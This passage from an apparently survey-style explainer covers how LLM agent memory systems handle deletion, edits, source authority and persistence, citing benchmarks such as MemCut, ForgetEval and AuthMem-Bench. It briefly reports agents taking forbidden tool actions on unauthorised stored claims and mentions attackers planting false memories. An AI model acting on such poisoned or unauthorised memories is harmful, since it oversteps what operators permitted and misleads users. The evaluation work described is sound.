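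After the deletion, asking questions recovered 10.3% of the secrets from the system in the top row, but the surviving messages still supported 44.3%. An operator who tested only by asking questions might therefore wrongly consider the deletion nearly complete. The agent's own search missed about 77% of the recoverable secrets [(44.3 − 10.3) / 44.3], compared with 5% before any deletion. The cleanup uses the same search as the agent, so it tends to remove the evidence that is easy to find and leave evidence that later questions are also unlikely to bring up.

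Native recovery better indicates what the agent will say now, while residual recovery is closer to a worst case. The benchmark gives the reader the relevant records, which someone would otherwise have to find among nearly 3,000 messages. The reader also chooses among four answers, one of them correct, which is easier than working out a secret with no hint of what to look for. It was not guessing, though, since it could decline to answer and never got a secret right from the question and options alone. The designers gave every secret a trail of evidence, so the results don't show how many real secrets have one.

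#### Why ten deletions were not enough

One of the secrets is that a company hired Arden Advisory, a firm that belongs to the wife of its own finance chief, Ravi Shah. Four links lead to it, and each link has two messages to support it:

- The company hired Arden, according to a contract and a note about who arranged it.
- Nina Shah owns Arden, according to a company filing and a letter she signed as owner.
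- Nina is Ravi's wife, according to plans for a dinner they are hosting and a table booked for their anniversary.
- Ravi is the finance chief, according to a staff list and the same note about who arranged the contract.

To block the inference, the software has to delete both messages for at least one link. With plain search over messages, the 20 candidates included the contract and the filing. The model deleted both, but they belong to different links, so each link still had its other message. Other records, such as a booking at the Arden Hotel, ranked high only because they shared words with the request. The list included both the dinner and the anniversary only when it had 50 candidates, and deleting them broke the chain.

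The same problem occurred throughout the benchmark, where the 20 candidates held only about half the supporting messages for an average secret. In tests on 144 secrets with DeepSeek and plain search over messages, deleting all 20 candidates instead of ten lowered residual recovery only from 52.1% to 50.7%, and removed about ten more irrelevant messages per secret. Choosing ten from 60 candidates lowered residual recovery to 39.6% and removed slightly fewer irrelevant messages. For systems like these, searching more widely works better than deleting more of what the search already found.

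Secrets that link several people or firms were the hardest to remove. Excluding plain search over sessions, the reader could still recover an average of 72% of these secrets after the model-chosen cleanup, compared with 24% of secrets that depend on adding up values, such as a total debt. The messages behind a sum tend to resemble the deletion request, whereas a link can be revealed by unrelated messages, such as plans for an anniversary dinner when the request is about a consulting contract.

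### Whether an inference counts as a failed deletion

MemCut counts a secret as forgotten only if nobody can work it out from the remaining records. This matches what many users want. Someone who asks an agent to forget that the finance chief hired his wife's firm wants colleagues not to find out, whichever record might reveal it. *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases* (2026) likewise argues that physically removing a value doesn't meaningfully erase it if the remaining data still reveals it. Memory agents strengthen the case for this standard because they make such inferences easy. A colleague would be unlikely to compare a contract, a company filing and a dinner invitation, but an agent can do so while answering a single question.

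The opposing view is that deletion should remove a record and whatever came from it, but leave facts that arrived independently. The company needs its contract with Arden, the guests need to know about the dinner, and nobody asked the agent to forget either. Cleanup is also error-prone. In MemoryBank, Nemori and LightMem, about six of the ten messages that the model chose to delete did not support the secret at all. A duty to prevent every inference also has no clear limit, since a public register might reveal who owns Arden regardless of what the agent deletes.

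The database paper describes a standard between these positions. The standard compares what someone can infer after a deletion with what they could have inferred before the value entered the database. Deletion has to remove only the information that storing the value added. For example, if other columns already revealed an employee's salary band, deleting the stored band doesn't have to hide it.

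AfterDeleteBench's control version is nearly the same test, because it shows what an agent would know if it had never received the message. By this standard, the agents tested in AfterDeleteBench failed when they repeated a code from a leftover summary. Most of the recoveries in MemCut would not count as failures, because the supporting messages don't come from the disclosure. In a check of MemCut, a reader given only those messages recovered 96% to 99% of the secrets.

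This looks like the right minimum for a delete function. An operator can test it against a control version, and it doesn't require destroying records nobody wanted to remove. But even when a system meets it, someone can still infer the secret from the remaining records, so the operator shouldn't tell the user that nobody can find out. It would be more honest to show her which records still point to the secret and let her choose which to delete. The software has to infer the secret again to make that list, so the list needs to be deleted too.

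## Edits made by operators and through product controls

When a shop cuts its refund window from 30 days to 14, the operator could tell the agent in a chat, upload the new policy document, or replace the stored record with a command. A memory system may handle one route well and another badly, so a benchmark that tests only one may not predict how the system handles the others.

### How an edit reaches the memory

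When an organisation changes a decision, it usually issues a new document and leaves the old one as it was. *Mem++* (2026), which describes a memory system for organisations, gives this as a reason a search can't distinguish a replaced value from a current one. The paper uses OrgMemBench, a benchmark with questions about contradictions between documents by several authors, and reports that memory systems built for conversation do much worse on it. Mem++ keeps each document whole, with its date and author, and chooses between versions only when asked a question.

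Other tests send commands to the memory store instead of using conversation or documents. Yang (2026) introduced one, ForgetEval, in *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting*. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes another, ArgusFleet, which sends requests to a live memory service called MemClaw. ArgusFleet checks whether a new value replaces a contradictory old one, whether a memory's origin is traceable, and whether changes reach the agents that should see them. The same paper presents both the test and the service, so results from an outside team would be more convincing.

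| How the edit arrives | Tests | What has to work |
|---|---|---|
| Remark in conversation | LongMemEval, Memora, STALE, MemConflict | The software notices the change |
| Numbered text chunk | FactConsolidation | The software matches the statements and keeps their order |
| New document | OrgMemBench | The search or the reader picks the version in force |
| Request to forget in conversation | BEMULA, Memora, *GateMem* | The software treats the request as an instruction and finds the records |
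| Command to the store | ForgetEval, ArgusFleet, AfterDeleteBench, MemCut | The command reaches the right records and their copies |

A good score on commands is no evidence that the agent would learn a new policy from a memo.

### What the popular benchmarks demand

*Harness the Memory* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed how the developers of 52 memory systems tested them. Of the 76 benchmark uses it counted, 29 were of LoCoMo, a set of ten long dialogues with 1,986 questions, and 18 were of LongMemEval. LoCoMo has no questions about changed facts or contradictions, so the most widely used benchmark in the survey does not test whether an edit takes effect.

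Huang and colleagues also used eight demands to rate the benchmarks in their experiments. The table leaves out two parts of MemoryAgentBench that don't test updates, conflicts or forgetting. ALFWorld consists of household tasks in a simulated environment, and BigCodeBench-Hard consists of programming tasks.

| Demand | LoCoMo | LongMemEval-S | FactConsolidation | ALFWorld | BigCodeBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
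| Write memories during the task | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Use a newer value | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Resolve contradictions | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Combine content from a long input | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Reason about time or order | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Draw on earlier sessions | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Learn from past failures | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
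| Remove or suppress content | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |

"Partly" in the last row is generous, since an agent only has to keep the old value out of its answer. As Huang and colleagues point out, none of these benchmarks requires an agent to delete anything on instruction.

The first row matters to operators too. In the three conversational and text benchmarks, the software reads the whole history before the first question, but an operator usually changes the memory of an agent that is already in use and has written summaries and notes based on the old policy.

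*Benchmarking Continual Agent Memory for Online Learning, Transfer, and Forgetting* presents AgentMemoryBench, which mixes reading and writing more realistically. Agents use coding tools, do household tasks, browse the web and hold long conversations, with different kinds of task interleaved. The benchmark tests memory of how to do tasks and memory about the user, with separate modes for forgetting and for conflicting knowledge. "Forgetting" here probably means losing something learned earlier, as it usually does in continual learning research, rather than removing a record on request.

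Interactive tasks can also reveal problems that don't show up in question answering. Huang and colleagues found that retrieving more memories improved answers about dialogues but generally made agents worse at household tasks. The best method on the household tasks scored about seven percentage points lower when it retrieved five memories instead of one. In the model they examined, attention shifted from the current situation to the retrieved text. An operator who increases the number of retrieved records to make sure they include the new refund policy might therefore improve the agent's answers but make its actions worse.

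### Commands sent straight to the store

ForgetEval has commands to replace a fact, retire an expired one, and permanently delete records. Each case stores a few facts, issues one or more commands and then runs a search. The system passes if the top ten results contain all the required text and none of the forbidden text. No language model writes an answer, so the test checks storage and retrieval but not answers or actions.

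The commands identify a fact by a search phrase rather than a record number, so the system has to work out which record the operator means. This caused little trouble on 1,000 simple cases. The store in LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, passed 99.5% of them, Yang's own system Lethe passed 99.3%, and Mem0 passed 88.8%.

Yang also assembled 385 harder cases. These are the percentages passed for some of the categories, with the last column showing Lethe when a language model decides which records a command affects:

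| Kind of case | Lethe | Mem0 | LangGraph | Lethe with a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar identifiers | 82 | 31 | 69 | 79 |
| One identifier written in different ways | 5 | 47 | 5 | 92 |
| One name in two scripts | 0 | 55 | 3 | 100 |
| New fact worded very differently | 82 | 82 | 82 | 82 |
| One of two facts in a record changes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 78 |
| All 385 cases | 63 | 68 | 63 | 92 |

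Suppose a customer with the address alice@x asks a shop to delete her data. Lethe deletes by matching words, so it may miss a copy of her address with an extra space. Mem0 compares embeddings, so it catches more variants but may also delete the records of alice.smith@x.

The cases with two facts in one record test whether a system can change one fact without altering the other. If a record reads "Refunds within 30 days; closed on Sundays", changing the refund window should leave the opening hours alone. Mem0 and the LangGraph store scored zero on these cases because they had no command for changing only part of a record. Lethe has one, but it passed only with the help of a language model. Yang treats this category as a check on whether such a command exists, and also reports results that exclude the category.

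Adding a language model raised the LangGraph store's score from 63% to 93%, about the same gain as for Lethe. This suggests the method works with more than Yang's own system. However, DeepSeek-V3 both drafted 253 of the 385 cases and chose the records. On 77 cases from outside contributors, the two stores gained 12 and 18 points, compared with 28 to 30 on the original set. The method probably helps, but less than the main result suggests.

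Settings can also affect whether a command works. Mem0 passed 68% of cases when it stored text as given, but only 44% when it used its own language model to decide how to store new facts. With the language model, it recognised every identifier written in a different way, but passed none of the cases in which the new fact was worded very differently and only 8% of those with dated changes. It tended to link the new fact to the old one and keep both. Yang ran Mem0 with DeepSeek-V3, whose output needed repair in about a quarter of the calls, so Mem0 might do better with the model it was designed for. An operator should still test with the same settings as the live agent.

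A system with high recall can still fail at deletion. MemPalace, which keeps everything word for word and has no delete function, failed all 385 cases. But it passed 60 of 150 questions from Memora's weekly histories, while Lethe passed 47.

ForgetEval tests only the search results, but some evidence suggests that editing stored notes also changes what an agent does. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which a user made a claim in one session and researchers tested the agent in a new one. The agent's notes sometimes stated the claim more confidently than the user had. Editing those notes made the agent rely on the claim less.

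### Who may change a value

If a system always prefers the newest statement, a customer's claim that the refund window is 60 days will replace the operator's 14 days, and the next customer may get 60 days too. According to *MoM*, Zep and similar systems settle conflicts by timestamp and cannot record a conflict as unresolved.

Systems can score well on FactConsolidation by trusting the newest statement. *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) reports that a program applying only this rule answered 80.25% of the questions correctly. The same user supplies every statement, so ignoring who is speaking doesn't lower a system's score.

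They also found 67 questions whose official answers follow from overwritten statements but not from the current ones. For example, one list replaces New Delhi with Grosseto as the capital of India, but the answer key still gives New Delhi. Such questions make up a third of the multi-hop set on the longest list. A system that follows the benchmark's rule perfectly would get them wrong, so low multi-hop scores overstate how badly systems handle updates.

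#### Reliable sources and authorised sources

Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky (2026), in *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory*, tested whether systems can learn which sources to trust. They simulated a month in each person's life and described it in five imperfect records: a profile, a planner, daily self-reports, an activity log and device data. The profile may be out of date, plans are optimistic, people misreport their habits, and the device misses some days. Each question has three or four possible answers, and a system may decline to answer.

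The best system learned from labelled examples how each source tends to be wrong, and answered 80.3% of the questions correctly. The best language model using only a prompt got 70.0%. Describing the sources' biases in the prompt raised accuracy by 0.8 to 5.9 points, depending on the model. A majority vote got about 69%, less than the 77.3% from using the single best source for each question, because several biased sources can outvote an accurate one.

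This tests reliability, which is how often a source is right, rather than authority, which is whether a source is entitled to set the value. The refund window is 14 days because the operator decided it, and a customer can't make it 60, even one who has been right about everything else. Likewise, in the earlier example, only the bank can settle what kind of account Amina has, however many people agree.

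#### The same claim from different speakers

In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested authority more directly with AuthMem-Bench. They took 50 customer-service conversations and made seven pairs of histories from each. Both histories in a pair contain the same claim and lead to the same later task. In one, the user makes the claim herself. In the other, the claim comes only from a source that can't authorise the task, such as a third-party report or a suggestion by the assistant. For example, an agent is allowed to update a user's profile to say she lives in Seattle if she said so, but not if only an outside report did.

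The software can omit who made a claim when it writes the claim to memory. Zhan and colleagues tested seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most of them adapted from existing systems, with each of seven language models. On average, the software stored the unauthorised claim in 26.0% of cases. In about two-thirds of those, or 17.8% of all cases, the stored version implied more authority than the source had. This happened at least once in 48 of the 49 combinations of instructions and model, and the other combination stored none of the unauthorised claims.

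When the software had to store the claim, it gave the claim too much authority in 55.8% of cases. That fell to 9.9% when the instructions also told it to record the speaker, any uncertainty and whether the user had endorsed the claim. The software still stored the claim about as often as before.

The benchmark also checks actions by comparing the agent's tool call with the one that the task requires or forbids. When a memory had no information about its source, the models took the forbidden action in 50.3% of cases on average. In a test that ran from the original conversation to the action, attaching an authority label to each memory cut forbidden actions from 16.9% to zero. The agent completed about 40% of the permitted tasks with or without labels, so it didn't avoid forbidden actions by refusing more tasks.

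As they stand, the labels would not protect the refund window, because AuthMem-Bench treats whatever the user says directly as authorised, and the customer who claims 60 days is a user. Zhan and colleagues say that whoever deploys the agent can choose the labels, so a shop could let customers set their own addresses but allow only the operator to set refund terms. However, the benchmark has no case in which a user contradicts a value set by the operator.

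*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) gives simulated users authority levels from 1 to 10 and has a model choose which of their conflicting instructions to accept. This is closer to the conflict between the operator and the customer, but it tests how a model follows instructions, not whether a memory store keeps track of who said what. In *GateMem*, people in different roles share one memory, and 2,218 checks cover whether the agent is useful, respects access limits and forgets on request, but not whose value should prevail.

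Some designs do rank sources. *LatticeMind* (2026) gives an example in which an authoritative policy overrides an outdated note, and the software marks the note's version as superseded. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) limits what the agent may use each memory for. At the lowest level, the agent may use a memory only as a record that someone said something, which would suit the customer's claim about 60 days. If two memories marked as contested disagree, the agent has to name both sources instead of choosing between them. This is sensible for Amina's bank account, but a shop wouldn't want its agent to tell customers that sources disagree about the refund window.

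A direct test of authority would need only two histories. In both, the operator sets the window to 14 days. In the first, a customer then claims that it is 60 days, and the agent should still answer 14. In the second, the operator changes it to 60 days, and the agent should answer 60. A system that always trusts the newest statement would fail the first test, and one that never replaces an operator's value would fail the second. Attackers can exploit a system that trusts the newest statement by planting false memories, a subject that *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* covers.

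### Whether an edit lasts

An edit that works on 1 June may stop working by July even if nobody changes the policy again. In the 2024 hand test, ChatGPT often altered stored facts when it later compressed its history. Three of the memory designs in Huang and colleagues' experiments also process memories after they first store them:

- A-Mem rewrites related notes when a new note significantly changes an existing one. A customer's remark could therefore lead it to rewrite the operator's note.
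- LightRAG, which stores facts in a graph, rebuilds the graph from time to time and answers from a saved copy in between. An edit might have no effect until the next rebuild.
- RAPTOR builds layers of summaries above the original records and searches all of them. Correcting a record at the bottom could leave "30 days" in a summary above it.

An old value can also return when the operator reprocesses old conversations. Suppose the operator installs a better extraction model in August and runs it over all the chats since May. It may find "30 days" in a May chat and store it as a new fact. If the software dates the fact by when it was stored, rather than by when someone said it, the old 30-day window will look newer than the operator's edit.

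An old value can return only if the old text still exists. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), which presents a system that records where memories came from, compares how other systems handle updates. EmergenceMem keeps the original messages, and Supermemory keeps the passage each memory came from. Memobase overwrites the old value and deletes the sources, and Mem0 loses the record of where a fact came from when it updates the fact. Deleting the sources prevents an old value from being restored from them, but the operator then cannot check where a wrong value came from.

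Kumiho, a system in the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, keeps every version of a memory unchanged and uses a movable tag to mark the current one. Ordinary searches skip withdrawn versions. This design makes an edit easy to check and reverse, but the edit stays in effect only while the tag marks the right version and every search uses the tag.

Operators sometimes need to reverse an edit, for example if the shop goes back to 30 days after complaints. Vinayaka ran Mem0 2.0.11 on 102 questions. The published fractions correspond to 10 correct answers out of 17 when a value had changed and stayed changed, but only 4 out of 17 when it had changed back. The samples are small, and the test doesn't separate storage errors from retrieval errors, but the difference is still a good reason to test a reversal even if the original edit worked.

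ForgetEval can't show whether an edit lasts, because it runs only one search, right after the commands. MemTrace gives better evidence because it tests agents repeatedly as a history grows. Scores on questions about current values fell over time, but later changes kept arriving, so the drop doesn't show that stored edits failed to last.

To test whether an edit lasts, an operator could ask a set of questions immediately after making it, then ask them again after the software has done its routine summarising, taken in several weeks of unrelated chats and reprocessed the old logs. Comparing the results with a control version would show whether the later answers still depend on the edit.

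### Delete buttons and trained models

Users of a hosted assistant usually can't send commands to its memory store, so they depend on the product's controls, which may let them delete a chat or a saved memory. If the product stores these separately, deleting the chat in which a user gave her address could leave a saved memory of it. Deleting only the saved memory could leave the address in the chat, where the software might find it and save it again.

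Before relying on a delete button, a user or operator should check the provider's current terms for four things:

- whether deleting a chat also deletes the memories that came from it, and the reverse
- how long copies stay in backups and logs
- which copies the provider keeps for longer, and why
- whether the provider has used the text to train a model, or may still do so

The terms describe what the provider promises to do. A user can check some of this by asking the assistant about the deleted fact in a new chat, but the answers can't confirm that a backup is gone. AfterDeleteBench and MemCut found leftover information by controlling or inspecting the memory after a deletion, which an ordinary customer can't do with a hosted service.

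Deleting a stored record also doesn't remove anything a model learned from it in training. ForgetEval excludes this problem and tests only the memory store. *GateMem* separates forgetting in a shared memory from unlearning, which means removing information from a model's weights. A good score on either test therefore doesn't show whether a model retains text that a provider has already used to train it.

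Some memory methods deliberately store information in the model's weights. Huang and colleagues tested one that turns conversations into questions and answers and trains a small add-on to the model with them. This method keeps no separate record of the refund window that an operator could correct, and their set-up defines no operation for changing or removing a single fact. On FactConsolidation, it scored 17% with the larger of two Qwen models, while the other methods scored 27% to 32%. With the smaller model, it scored 26%, close to most of the others. An operator could retrain the add-on with the 14-day limit, but would have to question the model to find out whether it still used the old one.
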